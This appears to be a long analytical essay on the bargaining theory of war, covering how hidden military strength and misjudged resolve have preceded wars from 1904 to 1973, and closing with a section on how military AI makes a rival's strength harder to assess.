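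Suppose A and B dispute a prize of 100 dollars, have even odds of winning a war, and would each lose 10 dollars by fighting. A can secretly buy an extra brigade for 8 dollars, which would raise its chance of winning to 70 percent. B then makes one offer. If B were sure that A hadn't bought the brigade, it would offer 40 dollars, and A would do better to buy the brigade and fight, which is worth 70 − 10 − 8 = 52 dollars. If B were sure that A had bought the brigade, it would offer 60 dollars, and A would do better to save the 8 dollars and take the offer. So B can't be sure either way. In equilibrium, A buys the brigade half the time, and B offers 60 dollars 60 percent of the time and 40 dollars otherwise. War follows when A has bought the brigade and B offers 40 dollars, which happens 20 percent of the time.

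The uncertainty in this example comes from A's choice to be unpredictable; nobody starts out with a secret or a mistaken belief. Meirowitz and Sartori think this explains why governments spend so much on military secrecy and often disagree about the balance of forces.

If A could prove to B that it had bought the brigade, it would buy it and receive 60 dollars without a fight. According to Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, Meirowitz and Sartori also found that war disappears when states can reveal their forces perfectly. The risk of war therefore depends on how often states can offer such proof.

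### When proof is cheap

Lindsey argues that adversaries can often show each other how strong they are. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, the Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky, beat back a Confederate attack. The Confederate general Braxton Bragg then arrived with about 24,000 men and demanded surrender. The Union commander, John Wilder, had heard claims of superior strength before and refused to give up without seeing for himself. The Confederates let him ride along their lines and count their guns, and he surrendered without another battle. At the siege of Fort Niagara in 1759, the British let the French commander meet captured officers from the force sent to relieve him. In 1887 the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria during difficult negotiations, and Russia accepted his terms.

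Strength is easier to prove than resolve when a rival can see it directly. Wilder could count the Confederates' cannons, but he could not have learned from any inspection how many casualties they were willing to suffer. A government's willingness to keep fighting depends on a decision it hasn't made yet, and even its own leaders may not know what they would do. A rival can only infer resolve from what a state gives up or risks.

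Lindsey points out that the danger of war in Slantchev's model would also disappear if A could easily prove its strength. In the mobilisation example, a strong A would then demand 75 dollars and get it, which is better than the 55 it averages by either pretending to be weak or making an unsupported demand.

In Lindsey's own model, states can prove their secrets completely and at no cost, yet they sometimes keep them and fight. The secret is how a state could fight, rather than how large its army is. Suppose A can attack B's front or go around its flank, and B must decide which to guard. The prize is 100 dollars, and war costs each side 6 dollars. A frontal attack wins 20 percent of the time if B guards the front and 40 percent if B guards the flank. A strong A has secret equipment that makes a flank attack effective. Its flank attack wins 80 percent of the time if B guards the front and 40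 percent if B guards the flank. For a weak A, a flank attack is never better than a frontal one.

If A proves whether it is strong or weak, the two sides settle and split the savings from avoiding war, which gives a strong A 40 dollars and a weak A 20. Suppose instead that A keeps its strength secret and B guards the front 70 percent of the time. A strong A wins 68 percent of the time by attacking the flank, so war is worth 62 dollars to it after costs, compared with the 40 it would get by proving its strength. A weak A wins 26 percent of the time by attacking the front, so war is worth 20 dollars to it after costs. It would get the same amount by admitting its weakness, so it sometimes fights too.

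If B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that A is strong, war breaks out 30 percent of the time, and A is weak in two-thirds of these wars. B could prevent war by offering 34 dollars at the start, which a weak A would accept. A strong A would refuse, but its refusal would reveal its strength, so it would do better to show its equipment and settle for 40. B would average about 65 dollars this way, compared with 72 if it risks war, so it doesn't make the offer.

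The weak A fights because B has to spread its defences against an attack that the weak A can't make. Lindsey calls this false pessimism. In the standard models, a state that overestimates its rival just concedes too much, but in Lindsey's model it can also defend the wrong place, which makes an attack more attractive. War is most likely when surprise has a moderate value. If its value is very high, B makes the generous offer, and if it is very low, A does better to prove its type and settle.

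Lindsey gives two historical examples. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi leaders knew how many American troops were in the region and expected a frontal attack on Kuwait to cause thousands of American casualties. American planners agreed, estimating 10,000. They instead planned to go around through the western desert, where they expected 3,000 to 5,000 casualties. The Americans could easily have explained this to Iraq, since more than 80 percent of the satellite navigation receivers they used were commercial models, and Iraq could have tested the desert by driving a few vehicles across it. But Iraq could then have moved its troops, so the Americans kept quiet. In 1756, by contrast, Britain overestimated the threat of a French invasion across the Channel and kept too many ships at home, and France seized the British island of Minorca in the Mediterranean.

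These cases show that the mechanism is plausible but not how common it is. The Gulf War is also an imperfect example of private information, since Iraq could have worked out for itself that armoured vehicles could cross the desert. Broader evidence suggests that secrets about how to fight are more common than secrets about whether to fight. Barton Whaley studied 63 attempted surprise attacks between 1914 and 1968 and found that nearly three-quarters involved surprise about the direction or location of the attack.

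### What a state can show without losing it

Slantchev's lecture notes describe another way to prove a capability, which is to demonstrate it without using it. He writes that during the 1973 war, Israel dropped paint on Egypt's Aswan Dam, showing that its aircraft could have destroyed the dam. He adds that such demonstrations are rare because they give the opponent a chance to find a counter.

States that expect to compete for decades also have to consider what they lose by staying silent. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) praises for its insight, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks the country. The machine deters nobody because the Soviets haven't yet told anyone about it. Most military capabilities that are kept secret have the opposite problem, because revealing them can ruin them.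 *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) argues that earlier scholars underestimated how often states reveal such capabilities in peacetime. It finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could replace it with another that does the same job, and when they doubt that the rival could counter it.

Revealing a capability can also help others copy it, a concern that Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, an exchange with Green and Long. A report by CSBA, an American defence think tank, treats the choice of what to reveal, how and when as an important part of competition between great powers, and argues that the Pentagon hasn't adapted to it.

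In the historical cases that Lindsey and Slantchev describe, the owner's choice mostly depended on what the rival could do with the information.

| Capability | What the rival could have done about it | What its owner did |
|---|---|---|
| Bragg's army at Munfordville, 1862 | Nothing, since the garrison was surrounded | Showed it |
| Bismarck's treaty with Austria, 1887 | Arm or look for allies, which takes years | Showed it |
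| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Make its use harder, but not stop it | Hid it until use |
| Allied mobile harbours, 1944 | Strengthen the defences in Normandy | Hid them until use |
| Chinese troops in Korea, 1950 | Bomb them before they reached the battlefield | Hid them until use |
| American route through the Iraqi desert, 1991 | Move troops west | Hid it until use |

A state can safely reveal forces whose effect comes from their size, or an ally's promise to fight, if the rival has no time to respond or could respond only by building up over years. It can't safely reveal a plan, a route, a hidden position or a device that works only against an unprepared enemy, because the rival could respond within days by moving forces it already has. For example, the Allies' mobile harbours let them land supplies without capturing a port. The harbours were useless for an attack on Calais, so revealing them would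 have pointed Germany to Normandy.

The atomic bomb is an intermediate case. It would still have been formidable after a demonstration, so American officials considered demonstrating it to Japan before using it on a city. They decided against this partly because Japan might have moved American prisoners near likely targets or concentrated its fighters against the bombers, and they thought the bomb would be more effective as a surprise.

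## Which kind of misjudgement has preceded actual wars?

Historians can sometimes use surviving cables, staff estimates and minutes of meetings to learn what two governments believed about each other before a war. Governments have misjudged their opponents' military capabilities in some cases and their resolve in others, and one mistake has often led to the other.

### Russia underrates Japan, 1904

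Before the Russo-Japanese War, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. On 4 February 1904, at the imperial council that decided on war, Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances of winning at even if it attacked immediately. The two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to nearly 150 percent. In the bargaining model, no settlement could then have satisfied both sides unless their combined costs of war came to almost half the value of what they were disputing.

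Fearon traces much of the disagreement to things the Japanese knew and the Russians didn't. Japan's intelligence service understood Russian strengths and weaknesses in Northeast Asia well, and the army had based an offensive plan on its intelligence. Japanese leaders also knew how much a decade of reform, training and investment had improved their own largely untested forces. Among the European powers, only Britain, Japan's recent ally, had a good idea of this improvement.

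During 1903 Japan and Russia exchanged proposals over Korea and Manchuria. Most historians of the war think Japan would have compromised if Russia had. The Tsar and his advisers didn't want a war, which they saw as a waste of resources in the wrong part of the world, but they made no real concessions because they thought Japan would not dare to attack. They misjudged Japan's willingness to fight because they underestimated its army, since a country with an army as weak as they imagined would have been foolish to start a war.

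Japan could not easily have corrected Russia's misjudgements. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese announcements about the quality of Japan's troops, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it would have lost the advantage of striking first.

Secrecy may not have been the whole problem. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, writes that many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt, and suggests that the Japanese army's concealment may have been the reason. If the reason was prejudice instead, Russia might have dismissed good evidence too, and the case would be an example of human error rather than hidden information. Estimates also varied among Japan's leaders, so a single figure overstates their certainty. Few senior officials were highly confident, and the navy asked for two more weeks to improve the odds at sea.

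### Germany discounts its warnings, 1914

In July 1914 Germany secretly endorsed Austria-Hungary's plans to crush Serbia, risking war with Russia and perhaps Britain. On 18 July the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador there that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia, but the warning had little effect in Berlin.

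Russia's warning was true, but Russia would have given the same warning if it had meant to back down. So German leaders could not learn much from it, as Fearon's result about cheap talk implies.

On 26 July the ambassador in London began to report that Britain might join France and Russia. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, worried that France and Britain might misjudge Germany. He told his assistant that they might promise to support Russia because they thought German mobilisation was a bluff and were answering with a bluff of their own.

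Bethmann was also hiding how far Germany stood behind Austria. If this came out, Germany would look like the aggressor, which could cost him the support of the Social Democrats at home and turn British opinion against him. He therefore avoided asking the British directly what they would do, and pretended to go along with a mediation conference proposed by their foreign secretary, Edward Grey. Grey may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July. By then Austria and Germany had taken diplomatic and military steps that made it harder to back down. European leaders also believed that striking first would bring a great advantage, so a few mobilisations were enough to commit both sides to war.

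Some historians, following Fritz Fischer, argue that Germany wanted a war. If they are right, an earlier British warning might have changed the timing or scale of the war without preventing it.

Fearon lists other wars that people have blamed on a misjudged willingness to fight. Hitler misjudged whether Britain and France would resist his drive to the east, North Korea misjudged whether the United States would defend the South, and the United States misjudged whether China would defend the North. In the last case the United States also misjudged China's capabilities, because American commanders didn't know how large an army China had hidden in Korea.

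### Two mistakes in 1973

In 1973 Egypt and Syria knew that Israel would fight if they attacked, but not how well. The first days went better for Egypt than its planners had feared. Its troops crossed the Suez Canal on 6 October with light losses, and anti-tank missiles helped them repel the first Israeli counterattacks. But within three weeks, Israeli forces had crossed the canal westward and surrounded an Egyptian army.

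Israel's own mistake before the war was mostly about Egypt's willingness to attack. Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep into Israel, so it explained away the troops gathering along the canal. Israel inferred from Egypt's weakness in the air that Egypt would not fight, which resembles Russia's reasoning in 1904.

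Egypt's uncertainty about the Israeli army may not have caused the 1973 war. President Anwar Sadat wanted to seize some territory and break a diplomatic deadlock. He didn't expect to defeat Israel outright, and he might well have attacked even if he had known exactly how the Israeli army would perform.

### The strong hope for collapse, the weak for fatigue

In 1941 Japan attacked the United States, whose economy was 4.3 times the size of Japan's and whose military capabilities were about four times as great. Other very unequal pairs have gone to war, including the Soviet Union and Finland in 1939, and the United States and Iraq in 1990 and 2003. When one side is plainly stronger, it is hard to see how both could expect to gain from fighting. Debs explains such wars with a model in which the two sides are uncertain about both strength and resolve.

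Two countries, A and B, divide 100 dollars a year for two years. Each year A makes an offer, and B accepts it or fights. If a battle is decisive, the winner takes all the money from then on. If it ends in stalemate, that year's money is lost and A makes a new offer the next year. Battles are more likely to be decisive when the armies are more unequal.

Suppose that only B's strength is hidden, A is the stronger country, and a battle costs each side 5 dollars.

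| | A wins | B wins | Stalemate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is weak | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| B is strong | 30% | 20% | 50% |

If there were only one year, a weak B would accept 5 dollars and a strong B would hold out for 15. A could offer 15 and be sure of peace, or offer 5 and risk war with a strong B. Offering 5 saves A 10 dollars if B is weak and costs A 60 if B is strong, so A makes the low offer only if it thinks the chance that B is strong is below 14 percent.

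With two years that count equally, A makes the low offer whenever it thinks that chance is less than 29 percent. This is partly because settling cheaply saves more money, and partly because a weak B probably won't survive the first battle to collect a better offer in the second year, so it settles for less. A strong country can exploit this fear of collapse. If A were the weaker country, battles against the weaker type of B would be more even and so less decisive, and the fear would work in the opposite direction.

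When only B's costs are hidden, adding a second year doesn't make A any more willing to gamble. A resolute B and an irresolute B are equally likely to survive a battle, so neither expects to gain more than the other from the second year.

Debs also finds that war is no more likely when A cannot promise to repeat its offer. A weak B that expects worse terms next year asks for more this year, and A's choice between the safe offer and the risky one stays the same. The lack of enforcement makes wars much longer in Fearon and Jin's model of wars with frequent offers, but Debs's model has only two rounds and addresses whether war starts.

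In the full version, each country is unsure of both the strength and the resolve of the other, and A is known to be stronger. Debs assumes that the weak country's prospects depend more on differences in strength than on differences in cost, and that the reverse is true for the strong country. Under these and some further conditions, there is an equilibrium in which every type of A begins with a harsh offer. Only a B that is both weak and irresolute accepts. If B fights and survives, an irresolute A makes a generous offer that every type of B accepts, and a resolute A makes a tougher one.

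Both sides can therefore be hopeful for different reasons. B can't infer the strength of A's army from A's harsh offer, because every type of A makes it. B's refusal doesn't prove that B's army is good, because a weak but resolute B refuses too. So A can still hope that B will collapse in the first battle, while B can hope to hold out until A tires of the war. In the simpler models, the more one side can hope for from war, the less the other can. Here the two hopes concern different things, and news about the armies alone would not settle the disagreement.

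Debs finds this pattern in Japanese records. Officials preparing for the imperial conference of 6 September 1941 thought it "well-nigh impossible to expect the surrender of the United States." They hoped that early victories in the south, or the surrender of Britain, might turn American public opinion against the war. Japan still aimed to exhaust its enemy's will long after Midway and Guadalcanal turned the war against it. In 1945 it planned to make an invasion of the home islands so bloody that the Americans would offer better terms. When the Allies demanded surrender in the Potsdam Declaration that July, Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki took the demand as a sign that the enemy also needed to end the war. He told businessmen, "If we hold firm, they will yield before we do."

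Japan's leaders then misjudged a capability as well. On 9 August the chief of the naval staff, Soemu Toyoda, doubted that the United States could drop more atomic bombs in quick succession. News of the attack on Nagasaki undermined his argument. Suzuki began to fear that the Americans would keep bombing instead of invading, which would give Japan no chance to inflict the losses its plan depended on. Historians still disagree about whether the bombs or the Soviet declaration of war did more to bring about the surrender. Either way, American losses in an invasion were no longer the main question.

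The evidence is weaker for the strong side. Debs uses statements from 1943 and 1944 to show that President Franklin Roosevelt meant to destroy Japanese military power. Those statements don't show what Washington expected of Japan in 1941, or that it pressed Japan then because it hoped for a quick collapse. Several scholars, including Debs in earlier work, also explain Japan's decision differently, arguing that its leaders fought at long odds because they feared a slow decline under American economic pressure. On that view, they mainly had a commitment problem. Their hope that America would tire made the decision easier to defend, but a more accurate view of American resolve might not have stopped them.

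Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has some of the same features. Most analysts expected Russia to win quickly, and Ukraine's commander later said he had been wrong to think that heavy casualties would make Russia stop.

### What cannon did to sieges

Case histories rarely show what would have happened if the two sides had known more. Tchaouchev addresses this problem by studying the fifteenth century, when Europeans disagreed about a new weapon and then saw it used.

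He gives three reasons why governments might disagree about a new technology even after they have all adopted it. Testing is difficult, and its results depend partly on a country's scientific resources and on luck. Armies also develop their own doctrines for using the weapon and may not anticipate how others will use it. In the 1930s, for example, the French army knew that German thinking about tanks had changed, but its own doctrine tied tanks to the infantry, so it underestimated how fast German armour would move. Finally, parts of a military may exaggerate or play down a weapon's effectiveness to protect their budgets. These disagreements only partly fit Fearon's definition of private information, because two staffs can draw different conclusions from the same test results.

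Europeans had used guns since at least 1326, but for a century the guns were no better than catapults. By the early 1440s, better powder and longer barrels had made it possible to break through castle walls. A few rulers saw this, but many did not. In a treatise on fortification, Christine de Pizan estimated that taking a well-defended place required 248 cannon, about as many as the whole kingdom of France had in the 1450s. Constantinople's land walls had withstood every besieging army for a thousand years when the Ottomans took the city in 1453, after a 53-day siege. They had up to 70 guns, which were no more advanced than those in western Europe. They fired several at the same point and kept firing so that the defenders couldn't repair the walls.

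Detailed accounts of the siege spread slowly. Greek refugees from the city didn't reach England until 1455, well after they had reached Italy. Tchaouchev uses this delay to compare places that heard early with places that heard late. He collected records of 357 sieges in western and central Europe between 1443 and 1463, assigned them to Catholic dioceses, and used the cost of travelling from Constantinople to each diocese by the cheapest route to estimate how soon news arrived. If seeing what cannon could do led attackers and defenders to agree on the odds, dioceses closer to Constantinople should have had fewer sieges after 1453, compared both with their own past and with more distant dioceses.

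The table shows the estimated effect of being one standard deviation closer to Constantinople, from the versions of the analysis with the most controls.

| Outcome | Years compared | Estimated change | Could the true change be zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sieges | Five before and after 1453 | 94% fewer | Unlikely |
| Sieges | Ten before and after | About 80% fewer | Possible, but fairly unlikely |
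| Wars covering the diocese | Five before and after | 2% fewer | Yes |
| Wars covering the diocese | Ten before and after | 28% fewer | Yes |

The 94 percent fall amounts to about one fewer siege per diocese over five years. The estimate comes from 73 dioceses and is imprecise, with a margin of error running from a drop of about a third to the disappearance of nearly all sieges. The effect was strongest soon after 1453 and faded after about 1458, as expected if the more distant places had heard the same news by then.

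Tchaouchev found no clear fall in the number of wars. Gibilisco and colleagues treat his result as support for the idea that uncertainty about relative power makes war more likely, but the result is about sieges, which were only one way of fighting a war. Tchaouchev suggests that defenders who knew an army with cannon was coming may have gone out to meet it in the field, where slow and inaccurate guns were less useful. His data leave out pitched battles, so they can't show how much fighting moved from sieges to the field.

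Even in sieges, agreement about the odds is only one possible explanation for surrender. Cannon also made the attacker much stronger. Attackers usually didn't know how much food a garrison had stored, which could lead them to demand too much. Once guns could break the walls in a day, that hardly mattered. A defender might then surrender because the contest had become one-sided, whether or not the two sides had previously disagreed about the odds. At Bamburgh Castle in 1464, the besiegers displayed their guns and threatened to execute a member of the garrison for every shot they had to fire. The defenders soon surrendered.

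The comparison itself is also open to some doubt. Siege trends in nearer and more distant places may already have been diverging before 1453, although year-by-year estimates mostly show no significant difference. Tchaouchev checked several other explanations and found little sign that states near the Ottomans stopped fighting one another to face a common enemy. The results also held when he left out England and France, where the end of the Hundred Years' War had changed the pattern of fighting. France's earlier successes with artillery in Normandy and Gascony did not produce a similar decline in places closer to those regions.

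### Evenly matched rivals

Researchers can also look for the effect of uncertainty by comparing many pairs of states, as Reed did when he linked armed conflict to nearly equal power.

A simple calculation shows why uncertainty about the outcome of a war might be greatest between equals. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two armies' combined strength. A knows that its own strength is 100 but knows only that B's is between 80 and 120. A's chance of winning is then between 45 and 56 percent. If A's strength is 500 instead, its chance is between 81 and 86 percent, so A is much surer of the result even though it knows no more about B's army.

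Researchers can't directly observe what a government privately knows, so studies of this kind must infer uncertainty from something visible, such as the balance of power. But equal power may be linked to conflict for reasons other than uncertainty. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) also notes that scholars still disagree about whether equal or unequal power is more likely to lead to a militarised dispute.

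Gibilisco and colleagues argue that governments choose how much to learn. A state that expects trouble has more reason to hold secret exercises, so private information may be most common where war was already likely. A state may also learn that it is weaker than it thought, which can prevent a war. The correlation between uncertainty and war, whether positive or negative, therefore doesn't show whether the bargaining theory is right.

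Reed's finding may be compatible with Debs's model, in which a large imbalance makes the stronger side readier to gamble. Debs holds the hidden difference between a weak B and a strong B constant, whereas in Reed's account it shrinks as power becomes more unequal. Whether an unequal pair is more dangerous than an equal one depends on which effect is larger, and neither work measures both.

### What leaders hear and what observers notice

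Leaders learn about strength and about resolve largely from different people. In *Informing the Leader* (2022), Robert Schub used automated text analysis on more than 5,000 documents from American crises during the Cold War. He found that advisers from some departments concentrated on the adversary's political characteristics, including its intentions, while those from others concentrated on its military forces, which are easier to assess. A president's sense of how well he understood a rival could therefore depend on which departments advised him. If he heard mostly from defence officials, he might get a fairly confident account of the enemy's army and little about how badly the enemy wanted to win.

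Schub's documents show what advisers told leaders, but not whether the advice was right. They also come from one country, which had unusually large intelligence and diplomatic services. An authoritarian government whose officials are afraid to report bad news may have a different problem.

In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo tested which clues people use to judge resolve. They gave members of the public descriptions of countries in a dispute and varied many of the countries' features at random to separate the effect of each. People relied heavily on military capabilities, the stakes, signals such as mobilisation, and past behaviour. They also judged democracies to be less resolved than autocracies, although a well-known argument holds that democratic leaders make more believable threats because voters can punish them for backing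 down.

The experiment's participants relied on capabilities when judging resolve. If leaders do the same, misjudging a rival's army will lead them to misjudge its resolve, as happened in 1904, when Russia thought Japan was weak and assumed it would not attack. Inferring resolve from strength is often sensible, because a strong army makes fighting more attractive, but it fails when a weak state cares a great deal about the dispute. The experiment can't show how often leaders make this mistake, because its participants judged invented countries at no risk to themselves, and there was no true level of resolve to check their answers against.

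### When the war is the only evidence

It is easy to find a misjudgement behind any war once the result is known. In the 100-dollar game from Fearon's model, A demands 80 dollars knowing there is a 30 percent chance that B will fight. This gamble is worth taking on average. If B fights, a later historian could say that A misjudged B's resolve, even though A had the odds exactly right.

Defeat does not prove that a state misjudged its chances. Japan's chief of staff thought the odds against Russia in 1904 were even. If he was right, Japan had a 50 percent chance of losing, and its victory doesn't show that his estimate was accurate. Some also fight when they expect to lose. Fearon's examples are the Finns against the Soviet Union and the Chechens against Russia, who may have fought to show that they would be hard to subdue. Judging them by their chances of victory would lead to the wrong conclusion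 that they had overrated their armies.

Lists of wars also leave out the misjudgements that didn't end in war. A government that overrates its rival usually concedes too much, and the crisis passes with little notice. If governments misjudge resolve just as often in crises that end peacefully, finding such mistakes before many wars is weak evidence that they cause wars. A fair test would need records from both kinds of crisis. Schub's documents are valuable partly because they come from crises that didn't all lead to fighting.

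The risk of circular reasoning is greatest with resolve. Others can count an army's soldiers and equipment, but often the main evidence that a state was willing to fight is that it fought. To show that a rival misjudged this willingness, a historian needs evidence written before the war, such as Jagow's cable of 18 July 1914. Even then, officials may have slanted their estimates to win an argument. Tchaouchev cites research arguing that European military staffs before 1914 exaggerated the advantages of attacking to protect their budgets and prestige.

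Recent wars are the hardest to classify because most internal estimates are still secret. One example is the 2026 war on Iran, in which AI-assisted air power played a part. Until the records open, outsiders must infer what each side expected mainly from leaders' public statements and the course of the fighting. But leaders have reasons to sound confident before a war and to describe the result as planned afterwards. If a war lasts longer than they promised, they may have overrated their weapons, underrated the enemy's will, or known the risk and kept quiet about it.

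## Does AI make military strength harder to judge?

At Munfordville in 1862, John Wilder learned how strong the Confederates were by counting their guns. Governments still judge much of a rival's strength by counting, now using satellite photographs. In 2026 Lieutenant General James Adams, who directs the US Defense Intelligence Agency, gave Congress an estimate for each class of China's land-based missiles. Three of the five totals were the same as a year earlier, so a year-old count would have been nearly right. Adams gave no such figures for China's military AI, although he expects AI to influence future warfare more than any other technology.

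The table sets some of his missile figures beside descriptions of AI from the US Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), which mostly covers 2024.

| Chinese capability | Public American estimate |
|---|---|
| Medium-range ballistic missiles | 1,300, unchanged in a year |
| Intermediate-range ballistic missiles | 550, up from 500 |
| Ground-launched cruise missiles | 300, down from 400 |
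| AI that steers and coordinates uncrewed vehicles | Systems on offer generally still need people to set targets in advance, steer remotely or give extensive instructions |
| Wingman drones for the J-20 fighter | A model at an air show, with claims about future AI |
| AI for command and planning | Experiments, while China works out its doctrine |

American officials may have better secret estimates. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that military strength is also harder to count in principle when it depends on AI. They add that tests of what AI can do are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to. They expect governments to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. They base this argument on other research on AI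 and war and did not compare governments' actual estimates.

### Who is in the dark

In the bargaining model, strength that is hard to judge doesn't lead to war by itself. It matters whether one side knows more than the other. The table below uses the version of the 100-dollar game in which war costs A 5 dollars and B 10, and A makes one offer. B has new AI-guided drones, and its chance of winning could be anywhere between 30 and 70 percent. A is equally unsure in every row, and the rows differ only in what B has learned from its own tests.

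| What B has learned about its drones | B's own estimate of its chance | A's best offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | $40 | 0% |
| A little | Between 45% and 55% | $45 | 0% |
| A fair amount | Between 40% and 60% | $45 | 25% |
| Everything | Between 30% and 70% | $35 | 62.5% |

In the first row, neither side knows more than the other, so both put B's chance at 50 percent, and 40 dollars satisfies B. The risk comes from what B knows and A doesn't. A's intelligence service would give its government the same wide range in all four cases, so the width of that range is a poor guide to the danger.

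Two governments can also disagree about military strength when neither has private information, if they draw different lessons from the same evidence, as some fifteenth-century rulers did about cannon. AI is new enough that this could happen again.

### Software on a vessel

Sputnik's *五角大楼希望将人工智能引入到装甲装备和海上无人艇当中* (2026), a Russian state news report, summarises a review by the US Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, of ten American AI projects. The Navy is developing target-recognition software for uncrewed vessels, and the Army plans to give its XM30 infantry fighting vehicle AI sensors that detect and track drones. Some of the projects are still in development.

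An analyst with a satellite photograph can count the uncrewed vessels in a harbour but can't see whether their software can tell a destroyer from a tanker. Once a program works on one vessel, the navy can copy it to a hundred others without building anything. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that nuclear weapons require large enrichment plants and detectable materials, whereas anyone who has an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can copy them instantly. Training the largest models does take a great many chips, and outsiders can estimate how many a country has, so the paper goes too far in concluding that AI development is fundamentally unverifiable.

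The navy that owns the vessels knows which program it has installed and how the program performed in trials. Its rival doesn't, so this is private information about strength. Software updates make it hard for the rival to learn this information. Wilder could rely on his count of Bragg's guns because Bragg could not double them overnight. Foreign officers who watched a demonstration of a target-recognition program would learn about that day's version, and the owner could replace it the following week without changing how the vessel looks.

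Proving what a program can do is also difficult. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) says that researchers have yet to solve the technical problem of how countries could show each other that their AI systems have certain properties. Even with such methods, the owner might keep the program's abilities secret, because a rival that knew which features the program looks for could disguise its ships. Iraq could similarly have moved its troops if it had known about the American route through the desert.

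### Weapons their owners can't judge

Russia has used drones with limited AI for navigation and target detection in Ukraine since 2023, according to Adams. These functions are most useful when jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. How well they work depends on the enemy's jamming, decoys and camouflage, which the enemy keeps changing.

Before such a weapon meets a new countermeasure, its makers know the program and the enemy knows the countermeasure, but neither knows how the weapon will perform. If they could pool their private information, they would agree on an estimate, though it might still be very uncertain. The private information can cause a war, but the uncertainty that would remain after pooling it is shared ignorance, which need not prevent a deal.

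Shared ignorance is probably common with AI because programs can fail in ways that their developers didn't foresee. A program trained on peacetime photographs may miss a repainted ship, and its owner may not find out until the enemy repaints one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds critical gaps in the reliability and safety of even the most advanced general models under adversarial conditions. Newer models may not have some of these gaps, but a wartime enemy would look for others.

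A state may also be unsure how well its own forces use the AI they have. ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) describes a report by two US House committees. The report cites procurement records showing that the Chinese military wanted servers to run the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. The records don't show whether staff officers trust the system's output, or whether it reaches the units that would have to act on it.

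The officers in charge of an AI system probably know how well it works, but their political leaders may not. Adams thinks China's leaders are still unsure whether their forces could seize Taiwan while holding off the United States and its allies, and that Xi Jinping sees corruption in the army as a threat to its readiness. His assessment covers the whole force, and AI is only a small part of it. But if subordinates hide a system's faults, the leader who decides on war knows no more about them than a foreign government does. The bargaining model treats a state as one decision-maker, so a fact known only to a colonel doesn't count as the state's private information until it affects what the leader demands or accepts.

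### Unreleased models and hidden access

AI companies keep some of their strongest models for their own use, and armed forces can adapt released models in private. According to the congressional report, the Chinese military has explored running several Chinese models on isolated internal networks, for software development and for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. This is a clear case of private information, because foreign analysts can test the released model but only the owner can test the adapted one. Analysts know that unreleased models exist and can allow for them, but they have to guess how much better these models are.

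A cyber capability is even harder to reveal, because the owner may lose it by showing it. Adams says that Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, has been breaking into American critical infrastructure networks since at least 2019, probably so that China could disrupt essential services in a crisis or war. The US Department of Defense found that hackers linked to the Chinese state had used AI to study target networks, trick people into giving them access and refine their commands.

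Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. Suppose A believes it has a 50 percent chance of winning, while B has hidden access to A's ports and knows its chance is really 70 percent. With the same costs as before, A won't accept less than 45 dollars and B won't accept less than 60. If B proved it had access, A would concede more, but A could also close the access and return B's chance to 50 percent. B may be overconfident too, since A might have found the intruders and left them in place to watch them. If AI helps both sides find flaws faster, B will be able to gain access more quickly but will be less sure of keeping it.

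Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, use formal models and historical cases to show that a state may gain by revealing a secret capability during a crisis when doing so can replace direct military action, make brinkmanship less risky, or make up for weakness on the battlefield. But Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that a government can show part of a system so that its rival wastes money defending against something it only partly understands. Displays of AI weapons are therefore weak evidence of strength. The Department of Defense judged that the AI features advertised with new systems at China's 2024 Zhuhai air show were either aspirations or modest abilities for narrow tasks.

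### When one side tests in secret

If neither side knows how well a new AI weapon works, each has a reason to find out, and Gibilisco and colleagues' result about secret learning applies. They assume that the opponent can't see the tests, which is more realistic for AI software than for older weapons because satellites can observe a fleet exercise but not a simulation inside a building.

In the 100-dollar version of the model, there was no war when learning cost B more than 2.50 dollars, but the risk of war was at least 25 percent when learning cost less. A defence ministry might reasonably buy a simulator to avoid fielding an unreliable weapon, but by making tests affordable, the simulator can make a crisis more dangerous.

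A simulator is only as good as its assumptions about the enemy, though. If B tests against its own copy of A's jammers, it may remain almost as unsure as before, as in the second row of the earlier table, where A makes an offer that every type of B accepts. The most dangerous tests closely resemble a real war. Trials of a traditional shell could stay valid for decades, but these test results go out of date whenever B updates its software or A deploys a new jammer. Both sides are then partly ignorant again, and B has a new reason to test.

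### What outsiders can still see

Much of the relevant evidence is public. Chinese companies have released models such as DeepSeek and Qwen with open weights, so anyone can download and test them. If the Chinese military builds on these models, foreign analysts know what it started from. The Department of Defense also concluded that China's models moved closer to the leading American ones in 2024.

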